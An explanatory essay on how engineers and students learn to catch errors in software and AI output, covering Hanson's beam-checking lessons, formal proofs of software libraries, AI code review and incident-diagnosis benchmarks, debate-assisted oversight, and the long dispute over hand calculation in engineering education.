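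Hanson's *Blinded by the Byte* reports interviews with 35 structural engineers at 10 firms. Their experience ranged from one year to 55, with a median of eight. They described how 71 specific errors had been discovered. Engineers found about two fifths of these using skills they had been taught. Nearly one fifth were discovered only during or after construction, when repairs cost the most.

An earlier article by Hanson (2006), *Quick Methods for Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results*, breaks down 87 cases from the same interviews. It combines 67 errors that the engineers remembered with 20 common problems and how the engineers would find them.

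| How engineers found the error | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Checking computer output against a hand calculation | 23 |
| Previous experience | Noticing a difference from a similar project | 22 |
| In the field | Discovering the problem during construction | 14 |
| Rule of thumb | Expecting a steel beam's depth in inches to be about half its span in feet | 7 |
| Visualisation | Tracing the path of a load down to the foundation | 5 |
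| Other or not recalled | Checking which building code applies | 16 |

Hanson thought that instructors could teach comparison, rules of thumb and visualisation, which together account for 35 of the 87 cases. The 2006 article doesn't say that anyone had taught the engineers he interviewed these strategies, so the later statement that someone had taught them is harder to assess. The interviews also can't show how often each strategy works, because engineers could describe only errors that someone had found.

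In 28 of the 67 cases they remembered, the engineers had found a mistake in their own work. In a later paper on the interviews, *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2021) concluded that designers should share responsibility for quality control with reviewers.

### Checking a loaded beam in three ways

Hanson and Patrick Brophy, a psychologist at the same institute, turned the engineers' methods into lessons. In *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results* (2009), Hanson and Brophy sort the skills they taught into fundamental principles, approximations and features of the solution.

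**Fundamental principles** are laws that every correct answer must satisfy, however complicated the structure. One of Hanson's classroom examples is a 30-foot roof beam under snow that has drifted against an air-conditioning unit. The load varies along the beam between 50 and 300 pounds per foot and adds up to 3,750 pounds. The two supports must together carry that total, so a student can reject any output in which they don't.

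**Approximations** replace a difficult problem with an easier one. If the same snow lay evenly along the beam, the load would be 125 pounds per foot. The student can then estimate the largest shear force and the largest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam:

Shear force: 3,750 ÷ 2 = 1,875 pounds

Bending moment: 125 × 30² ÷ 8 ≈ 14,100 foot-pounds

The correct values are about 2,010 pounds and 16,000 foot-pounds, so the estimates are roughly 7 and 12 percent too low. Hanson also taught students to predict whether an estimate would be too high or too low. With an uneven load, one support must carry more than half of the total, so the true shear force must be above the estimate of 1,875 pounds. A computer result of 1,500 pounds would therefore be wrong, even though it is only 20 percent below the estimate.

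**Features of the solution** are properties that a student can predict without calculating a number. Suppose an evenly loaded beam rests on two supports and extends past one of them. It sags in the middle and bends the other way over the support next to the overhang. The bending moment must therefore change sign between the supports, where the curve reverses. If the software draws a moment diagram with the same sign along the whole beam, the model is wrong.

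These checks start from the loads the engineer believes are right. If the engineer forgets the snowdrift in both the model and the estimate, the two will agree despite the omission. Hanson and Brophy also say that the three groups of skills work well for analysis, which calculates the forces in a given structure, but not for design, in which an engineer chooses the structure. Judging a design takes other methods, such as rules of thumb.

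### Fitting the checks into an existing course

Hanson added the checks to Structural Analysis I, a course that all civil engineering students at Rose-Hulman take in their third year. In *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results*, Hanson (2006) reports that he covered the same topics as before and moved only two of the 40 lectures. He put most of the new material into examples he was already using.

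In their homework, students first guessed some aspect of the answer, then worked out an approximate solution, and then solved the problem properly. They checked the result against the approximation, the expected features and the fundamental principles, and wrote an argument that it was reasonable. Finally, they explained why their guess had been close or far off. Any guess earned full credit, because grading guesses for accuracy would have encouraged students to solve the problem before guessing.

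From 2006, Hanson also taught students to examine their own reasoning. In one demonstration, he asked the class which way the end of a flexible beam would move, then arranged the weights so that it moved the opposite way from what most students had predicted. The students had to work out which assumption had misled them.

### How much the students improved

To measure the effect, Hanson put six multiple-choice questions in the final exam, each with one reasonable answer and three unreasonable ones. One question showed four drawings of how a loaded beam might bend. In one drawing, the beam moved at a support that would hold it in place, and another had a kink that a continuous beam could not have. Students had to choose the most reasonable answer and either defend it or explain what was wrong with the others. They had 30 minutes for all six questions, too little for a detailed analysis.

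Hanson gave the test to one class before he introduced the training, to three classes afterwards and to eight practising engineers.

| Group | People | Chose the most reasonable answer | Justification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 class, no training | 34 | 50% | 49% |
| 2005 class, trained in checking | 48 | 67% | 70% |
| 2006 class, also taught to examine their reasoning | 44 | 66% | 69% |
| 2007 class, same training as 2006 | 30 | 69% | 69% |
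| Practising engineers | 8 | 92% | 72% |

The engineers chose correctly almost twice as often as the untrained students. Training closed about 40 percent of that gap and nearly all of the gap in justification scores. Students earned justification points only for valid explanations, so guessing cannot explain the improvement.

Hanson did not assign students to the classes at random. The three trained classes had very similar scores, so chance probably doesn't explain their advantage, but the one untrained class may have been weaker to begin with. Trained students had also practised this type of question in earlier exams, so some of their gain may come from knowing the format.

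The lessons on examining one's own reasoning had no visible effect on the scores, which were about the same in 2005 as in the next two years. The checking lessons barely changed how students rated their own ability to evaluate results. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.5 in 2004 and 3.6 in 2005, while test scores rose by 17 points, so a department that relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that the training did almost nothing.

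The engineers were better at choosing answers than at explaining their choices. They may have recognised familiar patterns they could not easily put into words, or they may have written less because nobody was grading them. Their median experience was only five years, and all but one had a master's degree, so the test can't separate the effect of experience from that of extra study.

Hanson went on teaching the checks for more than a decade and added them to an elective course for students who wanted to specialise in structures. In *Blinded by the Byte*, he reports that the elective students justified their answers better than the practising engineers. Those students had chosen the subject and taken a second course in it, so the checking lessons may explain only part of the difference.

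### Finding the cause remained difficult

The exam told students that exactly one of four answers was reasonable, but engineers at work don't have that information. Hanson and Brophy also ran a more realistic test, in which students thought aloud while judging another engineer's hand calculation and computer model. The results so far cover about 30 students from the 2004 and 2007 classes.

| | 2004 class, untrained | 2007 class, trained |
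|---|---|---|
| Judged the hand calculation correctly | 10 of 16 | 6 of 14 |
| Judged the computer model correctly | 8 of 15 | 10 of 14 |
| Found the source of the error, among those who judged the computer model correctly | 1 of 8 | 3 of 10 |

Trained students did better on the computer model and worse on the hand calculation. Across both, each class was right a little under 60 percent of the time. Hanson and Brophy call these results inconclusive, and there were too few students to rule out a real benefit. The results still make the exam scores a less convincing prediction of what students would do with a colleague's work.

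Most students who correctly judged the computer model could not say where the error came from, whether or not they had been trained. Hanson seems to accept this as a reasonable starting point for a new engineer. He would like graduates to tell their employers, "I know my computer results are wrong, but I can't figure out why." Such graduates can detect an error but not diagnose it, which is useful only if the firm still employs somebody who can.

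Students also checked the hand calculation differently from the computer model. All 15 trained students whose methods the researchers recorded used a numerical check, such as adding up the forces, on the hand calculation, but only 5 did so on the computer model. The others relied on whether the model's diagrams looked right, which would not expose a result with the right shape but the wrong size. Untrained students showed the same pattern.

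### What practising engineers want universities to teach

In *To Teach, To Leverage or To Exclude*, Solnosky (2026) surveyed 35 practising structural engineers and 16 university teachers about structural software. About 97 percent of the engineers wanted universities to teach students to compare software results with hand calculations, and about 64 percent of the teachers said they taught this. Several engineers also asked for more teaching on how to spot results that appear wrong.

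For most methods of making quick estimates, the share of engineers who wanted students to learn each method was similar to the share of teachers who taught it. One of the largest gaps was for finding upper and lower limits for an answer, with the engineers' share about 38 percentage points higher. Teachers said that students who used software struggled most with interpreting results and drawing conclusions from them.

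None of the teachers said they taught students how to divide a structure into elements or choose a method of solution. An engineer would have needed these skills to diagnose the error in the Sleipner analysis, though not to detect it.

The survey measured opinions. The engineers wanted more teaching on nearly every topic but did not have to decide what to remove from a crowded course. About 85 percent of them had graduated from the university where the survey originated, so they may not represent the profession.

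### Practice on AI-written work

Hanson designed his course for conventional software. Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026), in *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering*, studied how students use AI when nobody has trained them to check it. At two American universities, 194 students solved structural problems by hand and then, about a week later, with an AI tool of their choice. They got the right answer more often with AI on three quarters of the questions. Second-year students tended to trust the AI's solutions without using engineering judgement to check them, while students in a fourth-year design course often checked them.

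The fourth-year students had taken more engineering courses, but there were only 22 of them and they worked on different problems. Swenty and colleagues recommend teaching students to judge AI output, especially in second-year courses, while continuing to teach the fundamentals. Comparing an AI answer with their own would not be enough for many of these students, because when the two disagreed, the AI was right more often than the student.

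Borse and colleagues compared two ways of preparing physics students to judge an AI solution. Besides the 15 groups that solved a related problem first, 9 groups spent about the same time, 30 minutes, criticising an AI solution to that problem. They answered 15 questions, such as whether the solution used the right physics and whether its mathematics was complete. All 24 groups then judged an AI solution to the problem about a ball in a spinning bowl.

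Several of the groups that had practised criticism noticed that the numerical calculation was missing, which was also the experts' main objection. Others noticed that the model had left a symbol undefined. The groups that had only solved a problem raised such objections less often. This suggests that knowing how to solve a problem does not automatically prepare someone to criticise a solution.

The evidence is preliminary, however. All students in a laboratory section received the same kind of preparation, so other differences between sections could explain the result. Borse and colleagues describe patterns in the answers but do not count how many groups found each fault. The final task used the same categories as the practice questions, which gave the groups that had practised criticism an advantage. Since everyone judged the same flawed solution, the experiment could not show whether practice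 made students more likely to reject correct solutions.

Programming teachers face a different problem because current models solve most beginners' exercises correctly, leaving students little reason to read the code. Partly for this reason, Pădurean and colleagues added bugs to correct programs, so students could rarely finish an exercise just by rewording their request. Students said afterwards that the exercises gave them useful practice in reading and debugging code and made them more careful about checking it. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test the students later, so it is unclear whether these students became better at finding bugs.

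General lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But it cites an earlier paper with a less encouraging result, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). Such lessons can tell students that AI makes mistakes, but students still have to work out which answers are wrong. Suárez and González recommend teaching students to check solutions as part of learning to solve problems.

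### The knowledge that the training relied on

Hanson's results are evidence that long experience is not the only way engineers can learn to recognise wrong results. A single ten-week course appears to have taught students part of what practising engineers can do, while displacing little of the rest of the syllabus.

The students were also able to check the software's output without studying the method behind it. Hanson introduced the software as a black box about two thirds of the way through the course. An engineer might similarly be able to check an AI tool's calculation without understanding language models.

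All the students had to take statics and mechanics of materials before this course, and they learned the checks while studying structural analysis. The 2004 class had the same background and still chose the wrong answer half the time, so that knowledge was not enough. The trials do not show whether the checks would work without that background. Someone with no engineering education could learn in a few minutes to compare the forces at the supports with the total load. Learning to predict how a beam will bend, and what that implies about the forces inside it, would take much longer, and Hanson did not try to teach it to anyone who had not taken those courses.

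## Whether automated checks can replace the engineer's own knowledge

Hanson's students needed courses in statics and mechanics of materials before they could learn his checks. A firm might not need engineers with that background if it could get the expected result from another source. Tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers can all provide it, and each leaves different work for a person to do.

### Tests can repeat a misunderstanding

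Suppose a client wants a gym floor that can carry 5 kilonewtons per square metre. Structural engineers would take this to mean the weight of people and equipment, excluding the floor's own weight. A programmer with no structural training takes it to mean the total load, including the floor, and writes a program that accepts any floor with a strength of at least 5 kilonewtons per square metre. The programmer then writes four tests.

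| Strength of the floor | Result the tests expect | Program's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 8 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 12 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The program passes every test, but two of the floors it accepts are dangerous. A concrete slab 200 millimetres thick weighs about 5 kilonewtons per square metre, so it needs a strength of at least 10 kilonewtons per square metre before any safety factor, and a slab with a strength of 5 could support only its own weight.

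More tests would not help if the same person wrote them, or if an AI tool wrote both the program and the tests from the same misreading. A simulation would not help either if the programmer entered a total load of 5. But a structural engineer could find the mistake by reading the four tests instead of the program, so tests can reduce how much an expert has to read.

Some automated tests need no expected answer. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and reports any that make it crash, so the person running it does not have to know what the program is for. But a fuzzer is unlikely to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

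### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a fuzzer can test only a tiny share of them. At a million inputs a second, a fuzzer would need more than half a million years to test every eight-byte input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Software converted each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into a formal specification, and Claude then wrote a proof that no input up to a certain size could make the program fail.

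The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, since a model that writes nonsense has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

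EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee applies to 239 places where the tests enter the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of Linux running on one type of processor. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover problems that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when the hardware malfunctions.

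Within those limits, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. But a library that never crashes can satisfy the guarantee and still give wrong results, such as an image library that turns every photograph upside down.

Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. It could do this because experts had already written down what a correct result is.

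Even a detailed specification may need checking against the real world. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The interpreter and standard Python then ran more than 1.7 million random programs, and their results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. The roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

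### A valid proof of the wrong property

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a proof that is valid but useless. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. The program always returns 0, so the proof checker accepts it, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

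A better specification would require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Anyone who knows what "largest" means can see that the first version is too weak, but far fewer people could see what is wrong with a proof that the gym program accepts only floors with a strength of at least 5.

Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often a proof checker accepted programs without checking their results. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to recreate an earlier system that writes code together with proofs. On one set of simple programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. In about 95 percent of those, the specification made no claim about the program's result, so the checker had confirmed only other things, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9 percent referred to a separate definition of the correct result.

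Their own system required such a reference in every program, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs in one set (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 in another (14.8 percent) failed tests withheld from the system. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although some failures could have come from translating the programs into another language or from mistakes in the tests.

A specification can also be too narrow. *VERINA* (2025), a set of problems for testing AI-written proofs, includes one whose input is a list and a number *k*. The paper reports that a model's specification required *k* to be smaller than the number of different values in the list, when *k* should also have been allowed to equal it. The specification therefore excludes the valid input *k* = 2 for the list 3, 3, 5, which has two different values. A proof based on this specification guarantees nothing about what the program does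 with that input.

Somebody therefore has to judge whether the stated property is the one people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a firm that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying this takes skill, but the failed programs are evidence for their claim.

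Engineers who review a formal proof may need to know the subject it covers rather than how to write proofs. *libshrincs* (2026) describes code for a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, with proofs written mostly by language models. Its developer wrote a tutorial so that people who have never used the proof software can review the work. These reviewers have to decide whether the definitions capture the intended scheme and whether the final theorem gives a useful level of security. A cryptographer could do this without being able to write any of the proof, but a proof expert who knew no cryptography would probably struggle.

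### AI reviewers and their false alarms

A test or proof contains only the knowledge that somebody put into it. An AI reviewer might notice that the gym floor's own weight is missing even if nobody mentioned it, because language models learn from texts such as structural textbooks, which explain the point. AI review is therefore the most direct substitute for an engineer's own knowledge.

Measurements of AI code review have been disappointing, though they depend heavily on the test. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five language models on 150 pieces of code. It scored them with F1, which combines the hit rate *r* with the share of flags that are justified, *p*:

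F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

The score, which would be 1 for a perfect reviewer, was 0.847 on artificial examples but only 0.066 on real pull requests. If a reviewer with a score of 0.066 caught half of the errors, only about 3.5 percent of its flags would be justified. Scores were also 15 times lower on large changes than on small ones. The models almost never noticed code that would run slowly, such as a program that queries a database once for every customer instead of once for all of them.

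Those models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, are well behind current models. Scores on real pull requests can also be too low if the answer key is based on human reviewers' comments, because a real error they missed would count as a false alarm.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) also found that models had high false-alarm rates, mostly because they did not know enough about the project and its conventions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) used 2,269 real reviews in which developers and reviewers went back and forth over several rounds, and found many false alarms and many missed errors. A developer who knows the project can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but one who does not may change correct code in response.

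AI has done much better at finding security flaws. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the possible flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 1,726, or 91 percent. The share of all existing flaws that the model found is unknown, because nobody knows how many it missed.

People still had to decide which flaws to fix first. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model's severity ratings were wrong for 14 of a group of 27 flaws, and 13 of those ratings were too high. Severity is hard to judge from the code because it depends on how an organisation uses the software and what an attacker would already need to have.

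### AI tools that trace the cause of an outage

AI tools can also attempt the diagnosis. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that in an early test, OpenRCA, the best model found the cause of only about 11 percent of 335 real failures. *SREGym* (2026) describes a later test with 90 problems in a live system, where the agent must explain each fault in words and then repair it, while ignoring minor unrelated disturbances. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) gives the best results so far as 72.6 percent for diagnosis and 78.5 percent for repair. The gap between the two tests' results is large, but the tests differ too much to show exactly how fast the tools improved.

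*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults recorded in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train booking service. To get credit, a model had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best model on the shop was right 78 percent of the time, and the best on the booking service, a different model, was right 68 percent of the time.

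These averages combine very different results for easy and hard faults. On the booking service, GPT-5 diagnosed 88 percent of the easy faults and 89 percent of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which mostly affected performance. The highest score by any model on the hard faults was 29 percent. GPT-5 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

The researchers also checked whether the models had collected enough evidence for their answers. In one case, the shop's currency converter stopped receiving requests. The system had a rule to send requests only to programs labelled both "currencyservice" and "production", and the converter lacked the second label. A model could guess this cause correctly from the rule alone, but to confirm it, the model also had to check the converter's labels.

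On the shop, GPT-5 diagnosed 68 percent of cases correctly. Nearly half of those correct diagnoses (33 percent of all cases) lacked complete evidence. To confirm one of these before changing a live system, an engineer would have had to know which evidence was missing.

Every case in that test contained a fault, so the test could not measure false alarms. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, measured them by asking four AI tools to examine a healthy system. Without the product, two tools reported a fault 67 percent of the time and the other two never did. At the higher rate, a tool that checked a healthy system every hour would raise about 16 false alarms a day. The tools identified the cause of real faults 75 percent of the time without the product. When it supplied information about how the parts of the system affect one another, they made no mistakes of either kind. The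 vendor has an interest in that result, but it fits the argument that diagnosis requires a causal model, which in this case came from software.

Automated scoring can also reward a wrong diagnosis. In an incident described in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users could not upload files because somebody had changed the settings of the system that distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer attributed the failure to a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database," but still scored highly because it shared many words with the correct answer. It could also mislead a manager without technical knowledge, since it describes the symptoms accurately.

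### Non-experts who judge with help from AI

An organisation could also keep a person in charge and use AI to make up for what that person does not know. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this by having people choose between two answers to questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two AI models that had the story argued for opposite answers and quoted passages from it. People chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help and 50 percent expected from guessing.

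This is a large improvement, but the judges lacked only the text and could understand any passage a model quoted. An untrained person judging a structural calculation may also lack the concepts to follow the argument. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and included tasks in mathematics and programming. Debate helped when the judge could not see a text that the debaters had, but when both had the same information, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

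The gym floor may be an easy case for this method. If one AI model's output included the objection that the program ignores the slab's own weight, an untrained person could look up the rule in a design guide. That person would find it much harder to judge whether the elements in Sleipner A's computer model were too distorted, since even specialists got that wrong. The method also depends on the right objection appearing in at least one AI model's output.

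### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI tool makes 100 errors, of which 60 are ordinary slips and 40 come from misreading the requirement. An AI reviewer built on the same model catches 90 percent of the slips but only 10 percent of the misreadings, leaving 6 slips and 36 misreadings. If the firm adds a second reviewer that tends to miss the same errors, most of the misreadings will remain.

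| Reviewers | Slips missed | Misreadings missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Two reviewers built on the same model | about 1 | about 32 | 33 |
| One AI reviewer and a different reviewer that catches half of each kind | 3 | 18 | 21 |

The AI reviewer's overall hit rate is 58 percent. If its two copies made unrelated mistakes, the second would catch 58 percent of the 42 errors the first missed and leave about 18. It actually catches 9 and leaves 33. The different reviewer has an overall hit rate of 50 percent but catches 21 of the 42, so a firm that chose its second reviewer by hit rate alone would pick the less useful one.

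Evidence on how far this happens with AI reviewers is thin and mixed. *SWR-Bench* found that a model misses different errors each time it reviews the same code, and recommends combining several reports. This should help with errors that a model misses by chance. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found that combining different models did not improve the results. The models may have missed the same errors, or their combined false alarms may have offset the benefit of catching more errors.

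Engineers can make checks more independent by comparing work done separately. The security firm Trail of Bits had OpenAI's coding agent Codex look for differences in behaviour between cryptographic libraries that developers had written separately to implement the same standards. Any difference suggested that at least one library was wrong. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that this uncovered several real faults. Engineers don't need to know the correct output in advance to make the comparison, but somebody has to work out which library is right, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the libraries share. Shell gained similar independence when it commissioned separate analyses of the Draugen platform.

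### The case for relying on automated checks

Automated checks should be compared with real engineers, who also miss errors, rather than with an ideal engineer. Programmers flagged only 49 percent of the wrong assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, and experienced designers missed the error that sank Sleipner A despite formal reviews. An automated check that catches 70 percent of errors could improve on what many firms have now, particularly where each reviewer has twice as many changes to read as before.

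Automated checks are also getting better and cheaper, while people's hit rates may not improve. The best diagnosis scores have risen from about 11 percent to more than 70 percent across successive tests. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Anthropic also compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which older automated tools rarely find, and the simplest worked best. A firm may therefore not need specialists to set up an elaborate system.

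Specifications can spread expert knowledge widely. A few specialists wrote the standard for zlib, and anyone can now check an implementation against it. If structural engineers wrote a careful specification for floor-design software, thousands of people could use programs that satisfy it without knowing why a slab's own weight matters. AI could also help clarify the requirement, for example by asking the client whether 5 kilonewtons includes the floor's own weight.

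On this view, most engineers would need much less knowledge, and a small group would need a great deal. Critics doubt the division would be so clean. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, supports formal verification but rejects the idea that AI will let people produce verified code without understanding its fundamentals. Working engineers must at least know that such proofs are possible and ask for them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but does not trust a system just because somebody calls it formally verified. People mean many different things by the phrase, and a buyer has to know enough to ask which property the proof establishes.

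### Structures, machines and plant

All these measurements come from software. Some checks should carry over well to physical engineering, because the laws of mechanics apply to every structure and no client has to specify them. A program could confirm after every analysis that the supports carry the total load. It could also have run the one-line shear force check on every wall in Sleipner A. Somebody who knew statics would have had to write this check, but only once.

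The same program would not have found the error in the Norwegian concrete code's formula. Even with a valid formal proof that the design satisfied the code, the wall would still have been too weak. Vempaty and colleagues could find faults in verified programs by running more tests, but finding the fault in the formula took laboratory tests on concrete.

Physical requirements also depend on facts that may not be in the computer. A program can calculate the effect of a snowdrift against an air-conditioning unit, but somebody has to know that the unit is on the roof. The soil under a foundation may be softer than the survey suggested, or a builder may leave out some of the reinforcement. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume that the processor works as designed, which is usually safe and much less risky than assuming that a builder followed every drawing.

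Industrial plants may be better suited to AI diagnosis than buildings, because their sensors produce continuous records somewhat like those of a cloud system. But an agent can often restart one component of a cloud system to test an idea, whereas restarting part of a chemical plant may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Sensors can also fail, as they did for the airline pilots, who had to use pitch and engine power to work out how fast the aircraft should be flying when every airspeed reading was wrong. A diagnostic tool would need a similar model of the plant's process to tell a failing reactor from a failing sensor.

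## Whether foundational engineering education will become obsolete

If software takes over more of the calculating and checking, universities may have less reason to teach engineers to do either. Structural engineers debated a similar question when computers took over most of their calculations. Some feared that graduates who no longer solved problems by hand would not understand how structures behave. Others thought students could learn this in other ways.

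### The dispute over hand calculation

The complaint about graduates is older than the personal computer. Brohn and Cowan (1977) asked groups of civil engineering students to sketch approximate bending moment diagrams from drawings of two-dimensional structures. They concluded that the average student was worse at this than teachers should expect.

A question of this kind needs almost no arithmetic. Suppose a uniform beam runs over three supports, A, B and C, spaced 6 metres apart, and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre between A and B only. The loaded half sags. Because the beam is continuous over B, the other half bows upwards, and support C must hold its end down. Brohn told students in the instructions for a later 20-item test that some supports could act in either direction, which matters in a case like this.

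Now suppose somebody has accidentally put a hinge at B in the computer model.

| Support | Correct force (kN) | Force with the accidental hinge (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.25 upwards | 30 upwards |
| B | 37.5 upwards | 30 upwards |
| C | 3.75 downwards | 0 |
| Total | 60 upwards | 60 upwards |

Both totals match the load of 60 kilonewtons, so adding up the forces would not expose the mistake. An engineer who expects C to pull downwards would notice the zero immediately. Brohn thought graduates lacked this kind of understanding.

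Brohn used the 20-item test in a 15-year study, with graduates joining the engineering firm Ove Arup as the control group. In *Structural behaviour revisited* (2021), Brohn was still lamenting graduates' understanding and calling on universities to improve it.

A complaint that lasts 44 years is weak evidence that computers caused the problem. The students of 1977 presumably learned mostly by hand, and the average student still did poorly. Hand calculation may have helped them, but it evidently did not guarantee understanding. Engineers may also complain about every generation of graduates. *Qualitative Analysis of Structures* (1991), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, describes its author's initial scepticism about such claims from senior colleagues for this reason.

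### MacLeod's reply

Iain MacLeod, an emeritus professor at the University of Strathclyde, accepts that young engineers may understand structures poorly but disagrees about the cause. In *Basic Philosophy*, he argues that engineers who calculated by hand learned more from examining the results than from doing the calculations. They expected to make mistakes, so they asked whether each result looked right and fitted how the structure should behave. Engineers who use software tend not to expect mistakes, and may pass the results on without thinking about them.

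If MacLeod is right, students can gain the same understanding from computer results, provided teachers make them examine those results. They might gain more, because a student can run dozens of variations on a frame in the time it once took to solve one. MacLeod still recommends quick hand checks, but he thinks an engineer's attitude to the results matters much more than who or what produced them.

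The Berlin simulator experiments support part of this argument, because students checked the diagnostic aid more carefully after seeing it fail than after only hearing a warning. Teachers may therefore need to give students practice with wrong results, not just tell them to be critical.

MacLeod also compares structural software to a computer chip. An electronic engineer has to choose the right chip for a circuit and make sure it works there, but does not need to know how it works inside. Similarly, a structural engineer can manage without detailed knowledge of how a program solves its equations. But MacLeod says the engineer still needs a good knowledge of force, stress, equilibrium and how structures deform.

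Sleipner A fits this division fairly well, because basic statics could have exposed the error, while explaining it took knowledge of the software. The comparison with chips fits AI tools less well. A manufacturer specifies and tests a chip, which then does the same thing every time, whereas an AI tool may solve one beam problem correctly and get a similar one wrong.

### What universities kept and what they changed

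*The future of structural analysis teaching* (May, Wood and colleagues, 2003) asked which fundamentals students needed to build a computer model correctly and check its results, now that much hand calculation was unnecessary. That question leaves room for teachers to drop a long method of solution but keep the principles behind it. American teachers were having the same debate, which *Structural Analysis Courses* (Nelson and Yehia, 2004) presented as a choice between computers and fundamentals.

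Some universities now teach hand analysis first and computer analysis later. According to *Teaching at the Institute of Structural Analysis*, undergraduates at TU Graz in Austria learn to analyse beams and trusses by hand, partly to sharpen their understanding of how structures behave. The master's programme focuses on computer analysis of plates, shells and solid bodies.

In Britain, Johnson and May (2008) surveyed what universities taught about structural analysis and which skills employers wanted, and identified several areas of concern. *Using qualitative analysis methods*, more recent guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers, advises teachers to stress hand calculation as a support for more advanced methods. It adds that staff and students can't compare a hand estimate with software output until they know how to use the software properly.

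It is uncertain whether these changes improved graduates' understanding. Brohn's study followed graduates over a long period, but a firm like Arup chooses its recruits, so their scores could change even if teaching did not. *Towards an Improved Teaching of Structural Behaviour* (Caprani, 2010) describes new lessons tried at the Dublin Institute of Technology. Third-year students worked with basic structural models, and final-year students learned how structural software works internally so they could connect it with their hand calculations.

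Caprani gave the students multiple-choice questions before and after, with generally inconclusive results. He found signs that such questions may measure physical reasoning poorly. Hanson's trained students did improve on multiple-choice questions, but he also required them to justify their answers.

The dispute was therefore settled more by compromise than by evidence. Universities kept a good deal of hand calculation, so their experience cannot show what would have happened if they had dropped it.

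### Forecasts that people will not need to code

Some technology executives have predicted that people will soon have no need to write code. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that the industry's job was to make programming unnecessary. He did not give a date. He advised people to learn a field such as biology, manufacturing or farming instead, which is an argument for domain knowledge. A structural engineer who followed this advice would study more mechanics instead of learning Python.

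In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic and the company that He and colleagues studied both reported figures of about 90 percent in 2026, but both companies use AI heavily, so their figures do not show that the forecast came true for the whole industry.

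Even if it did, Amodei was predicting who would write the code, not who would have to understand it. In the same conversation, he said that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

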